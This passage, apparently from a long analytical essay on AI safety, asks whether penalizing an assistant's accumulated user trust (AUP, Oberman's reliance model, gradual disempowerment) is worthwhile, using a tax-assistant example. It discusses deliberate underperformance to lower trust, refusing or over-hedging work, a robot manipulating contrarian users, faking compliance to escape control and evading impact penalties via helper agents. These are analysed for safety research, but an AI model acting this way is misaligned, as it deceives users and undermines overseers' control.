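Turner and Cohen were each partly right. A year of good tax advice makes the owner more willing to follow the assistant on many subjects, as Turner expected, and AUP would count that. But Cohen was right that a persuasive case for one action can largely escape a measure of general ability. Suppose there are 30 auxiliary goals, each of which needs the owner to do something different, and she would go along with any of them 10% of the time. General trust that raises all 30 figures to 60% produces a penalty of 15, which is divided by a scale of 3 and multiplied by λ, so it reduces the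 assistant's reward by 5λ. A single message that raises only one figure to 60% reduces the reward by about 0.17λ, or not at all if the designers didn't include that goal. The 2019 formula therefore penalizes the kind of trust that good advice builds much more than targeted persuasion, which is probably what a manipulative assistant would use.

Turner's later decision to measure the agent's ability to achieve its own goal partly fixes this, because persuasion then counts whenever it increases that ability. But Stuart Armstrong, another critic, showed that an agent can still defeat the revised penalty if it can create a helper agent that restricts its creator's later actions, and Turner largely agreed. For example, an assistant might persuade the tax owner to give a second program authority over her filings. If that program served the assistant's goal while keeping the assistant under tight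 limits, the penalty could miss most of the power gained.

Cohen also asked what "doing nothing" would mean for a chatbot. If it means sending a meaningless string of text, he suspected every meaningful reply would count as too great an impact. If it means replying as a human would, the AI would be allowed to have very large effects, because people sometimes have them by accident. Turner's answer was to start with a strict limit on impact and relax it slowly until the agent became useful, whichever baseline the designers had picked.

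In 2020 Turner went further and suggested that even a random action would work as the baseline, unless the baseline systematically helped the agent gain ability. That exception matters for an assistant, because an ordinary helpful answer systematically builds trust and so is the kind of baseline Turner warned against. Designers might want to use such an answer as the baseline so that the assistant would be penalized only for trust beyond what the answer earns. The tax assistant could then draft correct returns without a penalty, but only because the trust that comes from this useful work would no longer be counted.

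### Trust that people can withdraw

Someone might deny that trust is power, since the person who gives it can take it back whenever she likes. A woman who has stopped reading the tax returns her assistant prepares could start again tomorrow. If the assistant had secretly taken control of her bank account, she could not take that control back so easily.

But she needs a reason to start reading, and an assistant that abuses her trust has a strong incentive not to give her one. Similarly, a person who signs a power of attorney can usually revoke it, but until she does, the holder can sell her house. Her right to revoke it protects her only if she learns of the abuse before the sale.

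Her protection depends on her chance of noticing. Suppose the assistant starts putting a false figure in every return, and she has the same chance of noticing each time. If the chance is one half, she will file two false returns on average, including the one where she notices. If it is one in twenty, she will file twenty on average, which takes five years if she files quarterly. The results from Jones and colleagues suggest that low chances are realistic where nobody tells people the right answer. A single occasion is also enough for some harms. If the assistant persuades her to send her savings to a fraudster, she may not get the money back even if she stops trusting it that afternoon.

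Without any change to its formula, AUP can partly account for the possibility that trust will be withdrawn. Attainable utility depends on how people would react, so if an owner would notice the first false figure and stop listening, the assistant has little power over her later returns. Its measured power would be zero only if she noticed before acting on that figure.

The objection still matters, because Turner and colleagues penalize gains partly so that people can still correct the system, and an owner who can change her mind has kept that ability. A gain of 0.05 through trust is less dangerous than an equal gain through hidden access to her bank account, since she can end the trust without anyone's help. The formula has no separate term for this difference and reflects it only if the agent's model of the owner predicts when she would withdraw her trust, which is difficult.

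### What the penalty would mean for a language model

Turner became less hopeful about AUP. He told AXRP in 2021 that even if someone got the impact limit right, competing firms would face pressure to loosen it a little more. He also said that AUP did not address inner alignment, the question of whether training gives a system the goal its designers intended.

In 2022 Turner argued that reward is generally not what a trained system is trying to get. He has since added a more fundamental disclaimer to his 2020 proposal, warning that it treats reward functions as "specifying goals", which he now regards as a serious misconception. He now thinks reward works during training by strengthening whatever computations led to it. Training a robot with a reward for picking up litter makes it better at recognizing and collecting litter, but doesn't necessarily make it care about the reward.

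The reasoning behind AUP assumes an agent that calculates its penalized score and then picks the best plan. Today's language models have no objective that a designer can edit this way. A developer who subtracted a trust penalty from the reward would change which replies training reinforces. The model might learn to attach sources to its answers or to hedge everything, and the formula doesn't determine which. The developer would also need to estimate trust to calculate the penalty, but the tax owner's trust builds up over a year, while a training exercise may last for one conversation.

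*RLVP* (2026) tested penalties in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. When training used a penalty and no reward for the outcome, success at the task fell to zero in every run, as the system learned behaviour that avoided the penalty and accomplished nothing. AUP keeps the task reward, so it won't necessarily fail this badly. But an assistant can easily avoid building trust by giving unhelpful replies, and only the task reward would steer training away from them.

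The disclaimer makes some of the loopholes less worrying. Cohen's scenario involves an agent that plans how to evade the penalty, which a model that only picked up habits from training might never do. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though training had nudged it in that direction. But he is less confident than he was in 2022, partly because language models now learn about reward-seeking AIs before this kind of training begins. He also accepts that models often find unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program that doesn't work. A model could learn to keep measured trust low in a similar way, without intending to evade the penalty.

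Developers could instead leave training unchanged and apply a penalty when the system chooses an action. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP this way for language-model agents, replacing attainable utilities with scores that separate overseers give each proposed action. This penalty would count trust only if at least one overseer scored a reply differently because of the trust it was likely to build.

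## What a penalized assistant would do, and how much usefulness is lost

According to premise 4, an assistant can lower the penalty for trust only by being less useful, less reliable or less used. Suppose the tax assistant loses points whenever the owner becomes more willing to file its drafts without reading them. It could prevent that in several ways, some of which would leave her with much less help than others. A language model wouldn't have to plan any of them, because training could reinforce whichever response scored best.

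### Ways to keep trust low

The assistant's simplest response to the penalty is to refuse the work. If it won't draft the owner's returns, she has no draft to file without reading, but she also loses the full value of a right answer, which was 10 in the earlier example.

The assistant could instead insist that she check every draft. If it is always right and she complies, she gains 6 per task when a check costs 4, and 9 when a check costs 1. A warning might not make her comply. After three right answers, she has no reason of her own to keep checking when each check costs 4, and many of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often approved actions without looking closely, even though the software stopped to ask them. The product might have to block filing until she has entered the main figures herself.

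The assistant could also lower this owner's trust by hiding its record, because she learns only from experience. If it appeared under a new name for each task, she would treat it as new every time and check everything. But in the study by Jones and colleagues, people who were never told the correct answers trusted good and bad models about equally. Hiding the record from them would not change their trust, and it would hide the mistakes that might have lowered it.

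Finally, the assistant could make mistakes on purpose, which has a precedent in robotics. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen et al., 2018) describes a robot that handles bottles and a wine glass while a person watches and can step in. The robot estimates how much the person trusts it. If the person trusts it too much, it can deliberately fail to pick up the bottles, where failure does little harm, before it tries the wine glass. It does this only to bring trust down to what its abilities justify. A penalty on all trust would give an assistant a reason to fail even when it deserved the trust.

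When a check costs 4, the owner keeps checking only while she estimates the assistant's reliability at below 80%. To keep her estimate that low, the assistant must be wrong about one time in five and make its first mistake by the third task. Over 100 tasks, she gets 80 right answers worth 800 and pays 400 for checks, which leaves her 400, or 4 per task. This is 60% less than a trusted and perfect assistant would give her. When a check costs 1, the assistant needs to be wrong only about 5% of the time, and she keeps 8.5 per task, a loss of 15%.

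| What the assistant does | Owner's gain per task if a check costs 4 | Owner's gain per task if a check costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Is always right, and she files unread | 10 | 10 |
| Is always right, but makes her check every draft | 6 | 9 |
| Is wrong just often enough that she keeps checking | 4 | 8.5 |
| Refuses the work | 0 | 0 |

The assistant could also respond by making its work easier to check, which would make it more useful. Premise 4 omits this response. If each check reduced a task's value by less than 0.2 units, the owner would keep checking all 100 tasks and lose less than 2% of their value, without the assistant ever making a mistake.

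But few kinds of advice are that easy to check. If better explanations lowered the cost of a check from 4 to 1, the owner would stop checking after 18 tasks instead of 3. The assistant would have delayed her trust at no loss to her, but not prevented it.

### A price and a ban

The losses in the table assume that the assistant keeps trust low no matter how much the owner loses as a result. It would do this if its developers capped unchecked use, or if the penalty were so heavy that nothing could outweigh it. With a lighter penalty, the assistant could let trust grow when the benefits outweighed the penalty.

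Suppose the assistant's score for each task is its owner's gain, minus a fixed penalty *t* if she acts on the answer without checking it. If the assistant is always right and she trusts it, it scores 10 − *t*. Suppose also that it can lower her trust only by making mistakes. If a check reduces her gain by 4, making mistakes scores 4, so the assistant stays reliable until the penalty exceeds 6. If a check reduces her gain by 1, it stays reliable until the penalty exceeds 1.5. An assistant that could require checks would start requiring them at lower penalties, 4 and 1 respectively, but she would lose less than she would from the mistakes.

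Under these assumptions, the owner can never lose more per task than the charge, *t*. The assistant can always be fully useful and accept the charge, so it will not choose anything that takes more than *t* away from her. With a charge of 0.5, she loses at most 5% of the value of her tasks. Caps and heavy penalties on power would therefore cripple assistants, but not every penalty would.

This limit on her losses holds only if the score reflects everything she gains. Suppose the developers reward right answers but ignore the time people spend checking them. Requiring a check then doesn't lower the assistant's score, so even a tiny penalty would make it require one every time, and the owner would lose 4 out of every 10. This is a realistic mistake, because grading an answer is much easier than finding out whether it saved someone an evening.

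A penalty too light to change the assistant's behaviour also does nothing for safety. If the penalty is 3 and a check counts as a loss of 4, the assistant accepts the penalty and the owner still files its work unread. If a check counts as a loss of only 1, the same penalty leads the assistant to require checks. A fixed penalty therefore removes trust only where checking is easy. That keeps the loss of usefulness small, but it leaves trust in place on work the owner finds hard to check, where a false figure is most likely to get through. A light penalty would still have some use, since it would discourage flattery and other messages that build trust without helping her.

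Turner's AUP penalty applies when the assistant gains trust, not each time it later uses that trust, so the penalty should be compared with the value of the whole relationship. Over 100 tasks with a checking cost of 4, a reliable assistant gives the owner a total value of 988, and one that errs on purpose gives her 400. The assistant would score higher by erring only if the penalty for becoming trusted were above 588. If its score covered just ten tasks, a penalty above 48 would be enough. The same penalty could therefore be harmless for an assistant trained on long relationships but greatly reduce the usefulness of one trained on short exchanges.

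### Shah's three requirements

Turner wanted a penalty that prevented catastrophes without any information about what people value. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued in an online discussion with Turner about an early version of AUP that an impact measure probably cannot be neutral about human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let the AI do useful things, all at once.

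Neutrality and safety are easy to achieve if usefulness doesn't matter. Shah imagined an AI whose task is never worth more than 1, with a penalty of 2 for doing anything, so the AI would do nothing. Shah pointed out that this penalty met nearly all of Turner's published requirements for a good impact measure, because none of them required the AI to be able to do things.

Shah thought the conflict arose because what counts as a catastrophe depends on what people care about. If people had cared enormously about being the best players of games, building AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, would have been a catastrophe. A neutral measure would score building AlphaGo the same in that world as in ours.

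His example of a useful task was designing a robot to care for elderly people. He tentatively claimed that AUP would either prevent an AI from doing this or fail to prevent a catastrophic plan in some other case. One reason was that people might learn from the robot's design how to build a dangerous AI. He also thought that a penalty on changes in what people can achieve would stop an AI from ever helping them, and that a penalty on the AI's own abilities could have much the same effect. The argument about trust is a special case of that worry, because the assistant gains influence over the owner by helping her.

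Turner replied that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP could not pursue in some low-impact way. AUP did rule out certain methods, but he considered that a different and smaller flaw. He also thought that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to pursue many different goals, whereas people who lose at Go can still switch the program off. He expected AUP to take some account of human values indirectly, because if people would switch an agent off for doing something they disliked, doing it would change the agent's abilities and so incur a penalty. He had been working on the idea for only two months and thought it was far too early to call the problem impossible.

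Shah answered that if AUP relied heavily on people's approval, he would regard it as a way of learning human values, and it would no longer be neutral. He accepted that he had not proved his claim. Turner later wrote that Shah's three requirements were about right.

An owner's approval would probably do little to distinguish good trust from bad. An owner who doesn't notice that she has filed a false tax return is as pleased with her assistant as one whose return is correct, so neither has a reason to switch it off.

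In 2021 Victoria Krakovna told AXRP that she pretty much agreed with Shah that a useful impact measure probably can't be neutral. She mentioned an example from Stuart Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This doesn't matter if the water is ordinary, but it might if the water is special, and a measure with no information about human preferences would score both cases the same. She wasn't sure how much she liked the example but thought the general point was right.

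Krakovna did not think neutrality was essential, though. Designers could use human preferences to decide what the measure covers, or how much weight it gives to each option an agent might gain or lose. She was unsure whether they would still need a separate penalty if they had to learn people's preferences anyway, but suggested that one would make the system's reward easier to interpret.

For the tax assistant, such weights might penalize it only slightly for the owner's willingness to file a return without reading it, but heavily for her willingness to hand over her savings. The penalty might then preserve most of the assistant's usefulness, but it would no longer penalize all power.

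### Relaxing the penalty until the assistant helps

Designers also have to decide how heavy to make the penalty. Turner's advice to start with a strict limit and relax it slowly leaves open how far they can safely go. In the version he analysed, the agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

utility − impact/*R*,

and the designers gradually increase *R*. A plan with more utility and more impact replaces a milder plan once *R* exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility.

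He explained this with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for an hour's work, and a newspaper round pays $45 for four hours. The round averages $11.25 an hour, but it pays only $25 more than mowing for three more hours of work. It is therefore the better choice only if an hour of the worker's time is worth less than about $8.33. Similarly, an agent starts with the plans that achieve the most for their impact, so as *R* rises, each further gain in usefulness takes more impact than the last.

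A catastrophic plan might become the best one before the designers stop. Turner proved that they would have a margin for error under certain conditions. Suppose every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of the most impactful reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. Then no catastrophic plan can become the best until *R* is at least 10 × 0.3 = 3 times the level at which a reasonable plan is sure to have appeared. This margin is only a ratio, so the designers also need a safe starting point, for which Turner suggested the impact of making one paperclip.

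The largest possible gain in trust may be less than ten times the gain from ordinary help. In the example with ten good answers, the user's readiness to buy X rises from 10% to 60%, a gain of 0.50. Her readiness can't exceed 100%, so the largest possible gain is 0.90, less than twice as much. If this were the only auxiliary goal, the tenfold condition would hold only if ordinary help raised her readiness to no more than 19%.

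The gap is wider if the auxiliary goals include some that one user cannot help with. Suppose 30 goals depend on her cooperation and another 123, such as controlling a power station, do not. Her general trust adds 0.50 to each of the 30, a total of 15. An AI that took over completely could add 0.90 to each of those and up to 1 to each of the others, a total of up to 150, or ten times as much. The condition could therefore hold for a takeover if the designers chose the goals carefully. It would be harder to meet for an assistant with millions of users, because some of them run power stations and their trust would help with the other goals too.

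For harm to the users themselves, the ratio is close to 1. An assistant needs the same trust to get a false return filed as it needs to save the owner her evenings, so the honest and fraudulent plans have about the same impact. No value of *R* would allow the trust that makes the assistant useful and also prevent the fraud. Only the assistant's reward for the task could lead it to prefer the honest plan.

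Another participant in the AUP debate thought the most likely catastrophe would also look like ordinary help. People would rely on AI to cope with a world that was changing faster and faster, until they could no longer choose its direction. The participant saw no reason why this would involve more impact than the help people had wanted. Turner replied that a good measure would at least limit how far each system could push the world in any direction, which might slow the process. But if the participant was right, designers who relaxed the penalty enough to make assistants useful might already have relaxed it too much to prevent this catastrophe.

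Turner also listed the *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. One is that low-impact agents may be much harder to make useful. Another is that developers face pressure to cut corners on safety measures that take extra time. Relaxing a penalty slowly is one such measure, so a company in a hurry might start from a less cautious setting.

### When distrust gives an AI power

All this assumes that a less trusted assistant has less power. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a case in which that assumption fails. A person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear. Wearing the gear wastes time if the site is safe, and entering without it is dangerous if there is a threat. The person's trust rises when a recommendation is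 right and falls twice as strongly when one is wrong.

The simulations compared two ways a distrustful person might react. Under the "disuse" model, the person ignores the robot and relies on their own information. Under the "reverse psychology" model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

A robot that expected to be ignored had no reason to manipulate the person and did better when the person trusted it. A robot that expected the person to do the opposite of what it recommended learned to give bad advice whenever trust was low. If it detected a threat, it recommended leaving the gear off, and the person put the gear on. The recommendation looked wrong, so trust fell further, and the person became more likely to do the opposite next time. For this robot, very low trust was almost as valuable as very high trust. When trust was close to the midpoint, the robot slightly preferred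 to lower it, because mistakes changed trust faster than successes did.

Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for gaining trust. The reward was worth about 30 points at the first site, where the team could lose from 6 to 110 points, and almost nothing by the last. With several sites still to search, the robot gave honest advice in most situations, but it manipulated people again at the final site. *ToP-ToM* (2023), a later paper on robots that take people's trust into account, describes the method as good for team performance, but the simulations were less favourable when people started out distrustful. With an accurate robot and a contrarian person whose initial trust was 0.33, the reward raised average final trust from 0.22 to 0.35, but the average mission score fell from −768 to −833. When initial trust was 0.67, the reward barely changed the score.

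A penalty on trust is roughly this reward with the sign reversed, so it could push an assistant towards the situations in which the robot manipulated people. If a user followed an assistant's advice 10% of the time and otherwise did the opposite, the assistant could get her to buy X 90% of the time by advising against it. A penalty based on attainable utility could count this power if the assistant's model of the user were accurate. Such an assistant would have the least power over her when she followed its advice 50% of the time, and a penalty on trust alone would not account for this.

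The result is a warning about one type of user. The users were simulated too, and Guo and colleagues cite psychological research only for the claim that people sometimes behave this way. A business owner who distrusts her tax assistant will more likely ignore it or hire an accountant, and most lines of a tax return have no obvious opposite.

### When a stronger penalty makes things worse

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that heavier penalties are safer. It models a population of AI systems in which the types that replicate fastest come to dominate. Humans restrict the replication of systems they judge to be self-directed, meaning systems that put all their resources into replicating instead of helping people. A system can stay self-directed and risk this penalty, comply by helping people, spend resources to appear helpful,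 or spend resources to escape human control.

In the paper's main example, complying reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking compliance reduces it by 15%, and escaping reduces it by 20%. Humans misjudge a system 10% of the time. Complying is the best option only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. Below that range, a system does better by staying self-directed. Above it, faking is better, because humans sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake, and a heavier penalty makes each mistake more damaging. If humans never made such mistakes, there would be no upper limit, and complying would beat faking however heavy the penalty.

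This model does not show that low trust is dangerous. Lo and Zhao penalize self-directed behaviour, not trust, and describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. The model applies to trust only by analogy, because a developer would have to measure trust and could get it wrong. If people trusted an assistant from the start, for example, it could look as if the assistant had won them over. An assistant could also fake low trust by getting users to tick a box saying they have read the return.

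The analogy may be too optimistic. In Lo and Zhao's example, complying can be the better choice only because faking takes more effort. With trust the reverse is probably true, since ticking a box takes a second and reading the return takes an evening. When faking takes less effort than complying, the upper limit in their formula falls below zero, and no penalty makes complying the better choice. A developer who penalized unchecked filing would therefore also need a way to tell whether the owner had read the return.

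## The case for limiting trust itself

If an assistant has to keep the tax owner checking every draft, she can lose 40% or more of its value. The best argument for accepting that loss comes from Oberman's model of an AI that can only give advice. He is responding to boxing, an old AI safety proposal that confines an AI to answering questions on the theory that people can always ignore the answers. He objects that people can ignore any single answer, but their reliance builds up over the whole relationship, and they don't feel it as a loss. For example, when the tax owner stopped reading her returns, she noticed that she had her evenings free again.

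### What a person can still guarantee

As before, ε is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, she does what she would have done without it.

Oberman measures her power by how well her best plan would do if the adviser sent the messages that are worst for her. In his smallest example, she chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth nothing. Alone, she always does the hard task. If she follows the advice with probability ε and the adviser might recommend the easy task every time, she can guarantee herself only 1 − ε per round, which is 0.7 when she follows the advice 30% of the time.

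More reliance cannot raise this guarantee. An adviser she follows half the time can do everything it could do when she followed it 30% of the time, because in the extra 20% it can recommend whatever she was going to do anyway. It can also use that 20% to recommend something worse. The proof assumes the adviser can recommend anything she might do, which Oberman considers realistic for a language model.

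An adviser that always recommends the hard task does her no harm, since she gets 1 every round, as she would alone. Her guarantee is still only 1 − ε, because she could not resist if the advice changed. This follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her arbitrarily, even if they never do. By that standard, an honest tax assistant has reduced the owner's power even though every return was correct.

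*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a different standard, counting someone as disempowered only to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, or her value judgments and actions do not reflect her own values. In its view, a person who gets GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but not power. By Oberman's standard, the driver who can no longer work out the route without directions has lost power. The paper's definition seems better for judging whether an assistant has harmed anyone so far, but Oberman's seems better for deciding how much to risk on an assistant whose future honesty nobody can verify.

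His measure also leaves out much of what makes advice useful. It assumes that a person who doesn't follow the advice acts as if she had never read it, so a driver who hears "turn left" can't infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. And since the worst possible adviser never helps, her guarantee can't exceed what she could achieve alone. Oberman credits actual help separately, but the guarantee itself measures only what she could lose by relying on the adviser, so the owner would still have to decide whether her evenings are worth that risk.

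### When building reliance pays

The risk matters more if advisers have a reason to build reliance, and Oberman shows when an adviser rewarded by approval has one. In each round, the adviser earns approval for the content of its message, plus α × ε, because someone who already defers to it will rate the same answer more highly. The most helpful answer builds no reliance, while a message that fosters dependence earns *c* less approval but raises ε by η(1 − ε). The discount factor γ is the weight the adviser gives the next round's approval relative to this round's, so an adviser with γ close to 1 is patient.

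Building reliance starts to pay once γ exceeds

γ* = *c* / (αη + *c*(1 − δ)),

where δ is again the rate at which reliance fades. The adviser needs less patience if the lost approval is small, if reliance earns it a lot of extra approval, or if reliance grows quickly. It needs more if reliance fades quickly.

In the paper's main example, α is 1, *c* is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, so the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. A less patient adviser always gives the helpful answer. A more patient one builds reliance first and then stops, because each message adds less as ε rises. Starting from no reliance, the formulas give these results:

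| Discount factor | Rounds spent building reliance | Share of behaviour that then follows the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 64 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 229 | 90% |

Session length also matters. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no reliance at the start of each session, a reliance-building message in the first round loses 0.1 of approval and adds 0.01 in every later round. In a 15-round session, the 14 later rounds return only 0.097 after discounting, so the adviser never builds reliance. One more round raises the return to 0.102, which is enough for the adviser to build it.

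The person would barely notice the difference between these two sessions, since only the first of the 16 messages is worth sending and it raises her reliance to just 1%. The example shows that an adviser with the same reward can behave differently depending on how long people use it. Oberman concludes that safety tests need to consider an assistant's memory and the length of its relationships as well as the model.

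The evidence suggests that building reliance may not reduce approval at first, although the argument so far assumes that it does. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked to sycophantic models, which tend to affirm whatever the user already thinks. Participants rated these models' answers 9% higher in quality than those of a less sycophantic model, and were 13% more likely to say they would use the sycophantic model again.

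Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Conversations flagged as moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than average. Severe cases were rare, though. The most common severe type appeared in 0.076% of a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

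Developers do not train assistants directly on users' ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts what people will like and is used in training. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgment. The model neither favored nor penalized replies that did so by much. If that holds for reliance-building messages, *c* is close to zero, and so is the threshold γ*. An adviser that gives any weight to later rounds would then build reliance, even in a session of two rounds.

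People may also come to rely on an assistant for reasons that have little to do with good advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study in which users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. When participants could choose between styles of response, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice. Users may not follow the advice they ask for, but asking gives the assistant more chances to influence them.

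### Checks, caps and resets

A developer might measure how much people rely on an assistant at launch and certify that the level is low. In Oberman's model, this certificate is almost useless because later conversations change how much people rely on the assistant. An adviser that nobody followed on the first day would pass, but if it were patient, reliance could later reach 47% or 90%. Testing how far each message could shift a person's behaviour doesn't help either if the limit is the current value of ε, the fraction of her behaviour that follows advice. Every message would pass because none can shift her behaviour by more than ε.

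A cap does better because it holds ε below a fixed maximum whatever happens in the conversation, but something outside the conversation has to enforce it. For the tax owner, filing software might enforce the cap by letting her submit no more than one return in twenty unread. In the example with the hard and easy tasks, a 5% cap would keep her guarantee at 0.95 or higher per round.

The protection is weaker when one bad round can damage all the later ones. Oberman proves that the person's total loss is then at most the cap divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.95, the most she could earn in total is 20, and a cap of 5% limits her loss to 0.05/0.0025, which is also 20, so that cap guarantees her nothing. A cap of 1% limits the loss to 4. These are worst-case limits and her actual loss could be much smaller, but they suggest that a cap might have to be very tight.

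A tight cap would also take away most of what the owner saves by trusting the assistant. In the earlier tax example, with a checking cost of 4, an owner who may file only 5% of the drafts unread averages 6.2 per task instead of 10. With a checking cost of 1, she averages 9.05, so the same cap would be much easier to accept.

A memory reset returns reliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. If the reset comes before the adviser's later gains make up for the approval it lost by building reliance, the adviser has no reason to build it. In the example, making up for the loss takes about 15.6 rounds. A cap doesn't remove the incentive to build reliance, because an adviser can still gain by raising it to the maximum. But a reset doesn't limit reliance within a session, and someone who arrives trusting the adviser, as many people did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues,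 starts each session with high reliance.

It is also unclear how a developer would carry out such a reset. If the developer wiped the assistant's memory, the owner would still remember a year of good drafts. A developer could get much the same effect on the incentive by rewarding the assistant only for approval within a single session. The owner's trust could still accumulate from session to session, but the assistant would gain nothing in one session from her reliance in the next.

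Neither safeguard undoes harm that has already happened. Oberman imagines a person who starts in a good state and can move to a bad state, which she can never leave. If an adviser always steers her towards the bad state and she follows its advice 5% of the time, her chance of still being in the good state is 49% after 14 rounds and 8% after 50. He therefore recommends installing the safeguards at deployment.

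Oberman concedes that a reset, like a cap, makes an assistant less useful because it loses memory and continuity that benefit people. An assistant that forgot the firm's accounts after every session would have to ask for them again each quarter. He adds that neither safeguard prevents people's skills from fading through disuse. That loss would leave the owner less able to manage alone even if the assistant never tried to influence her.

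### If helpful answers build reliance too

In the model as it stands, a penalty on reliance makes the adviser more useful. If the developers subtract 0.5 × ε from its reward in each round and the discount factor is 0.95, the first reliance-building message loses the adviser 0.1 and gains it only 0.095. The adviser therefore sends the most helpful answer every time, and the alignment tax is zero.

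This works only because the most helpful answer builds no reliance, which contradicts premise 2 and Oberman's own driving example. Oberman deliberately left the quality of advice out of the model so that its guarantees would hold however good or bad the advice is. But the omission matters a great deal in judging how a penalty would affect usefulness.

His equations can also describe an adviser whose most helpful answer builds reliance as fast as flattery does, with η at 0.01 for both. It has no reason to flatter, because the helpful answer earns more approval and builds the same reliance. It still reaches the levels in the table, 47% after 64 rounds and 90% after 229, while giving the best answers it can. The person's guarantee falls as far as it did with the flatterer. Removing the adviser's incentive to manipulate her would not prevent this, because it isn't trying to manipulate her.

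A penalty on reliance now applies to the good answers. Suppose the adviser can also send a reply that builds no reliance but earns 0.1 less approval, such as a tax draft with so many caveats that the owner has to redo it. A penalty of 0.5 × ε would not change which reply the adviser sends, so reliance would keep growing. To have any effect, the penalty must exceed the approval that reliance brings, 1 × ε, plus the 0.1 of extra approval for the helpful answer.

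With a discount factor of 0.95, always being helpful is worth 0.1/0.05 = 2 in extra approval over the whole relationship. The discounted total of the reliance that builds up is about 3.19. The adviser therefore switches to the worse reply when the penalty exceeds 1 + 2/3.19, or about 1.63 × ε. No penalty of this kind preserves both the adviser's helpfulness and the person's guarantee. Below that level the adviser stays helpful but her guarantee falls, while above it her guarantee stays intact but she gets the worse reply every time.

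So the objection to power penalties survives the model, at least for penalties heavy enough to hold reliance down.

Oberman's case for a cap also holds, because his results about guarantees don't depend on which messages build reliance. If good answers build it too, the cap becomes more important, since better incentives would no longer be enough. But a cap, like a heavy penalty, also stops people from relying on answers that deserve it. Accepting that drawback to protect against an assistant that turns out to be dishonest seems reasonable for the owner's savings, but much less so for her quarterly returns, where a false figure is usually easier to correct.

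### When everyone delegates

The owner might reasonably decline that insurance if she were the only person affected, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think others are affected too. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI ever tried to take control.

The argument begins with two reasons that economies, governments and cultures serve people. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems need people to work, pay taxes and enforce laws. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, whereas a government funded by oil revenue can ignore its citizens more. If AI takes over most of the work, governments and firms will have less need of people. Those that keep people in charge may also lose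 out to competitors that don't. As people lose economic influence, they will also have less political influence to win it back.

One way this could happen is through advice. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Each request might be sensible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that individually reasonable decisions to delegate can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course.

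If the business owner is the only one filing AI-prepared tax returns without reading them, she can always go back to her accountant. But if nearly every firm does the same, fewer people will train as accountants, and the tax authority may be using AI to review the returns. Eventually there might be hardly anyone left who could tell whether the system was applying the law correctly. She would not consider this loss when deciding whether to read her own returns, because they make almost no difference to it.

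Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who notice what is happening, organize and fight back. That is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable, though it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining control, so dependence and temporary delegation don't qualify on their own.

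Even if the danger is real, penalizing each assistant for the trust it gains may be the wrong response. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from human interests even when every AI system does what its users ask. Most of their remedies are therefore for institutions, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing revenue from AI to support human participation, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. A trust penalty on tax assistants would do little to achieve these goals. A firm may replace its accountants because software is cheaper, even if nobody trusts the software too much.

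Competition would also weaken the penalty, because customers can switch to assistants without it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same problem with any limit on AI's influence, because the more value is lost to a limit, the more people gain by getting around it. They think such limits will mostly be stopgaps.

This reply is convincing for ordinary users, but the people who run the institutions use assistants too. Oberman points out that the people who set a cap may be under the influence it is supposed to limit, and that his guarantee covers one relationship at a time. A legislator who can't judge an AI's advice about AI regulation is poorly placed to regulate AI. The case for limiting trust is therefore stronger for legislators, judges and auditors, whose job is to check other people's decisions, than for small firms that want help with their tax.

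## Penalizing how trust is used

A developer who wants to keep the benefits of trust could let it grow freely and charge the assistant only for misusing it. A simple version of this charge is

charge = readiness × max(*W*(honest) − *W*(given), 0).

Readiness is the chance that the person acts on the advice without checking it. *W*(given) is how well off she is if she acts on the advice she got. *W*(honest) is how well off she would have been if the assistant had told her what it believed and left out nothing that mattered to her decision.

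In the earlier tax example, a correct return was worth 10 to the owner and a wrong one that she filed unread was worth −20, so a deliberately false draft leaves her 30 worse off than an honest one.

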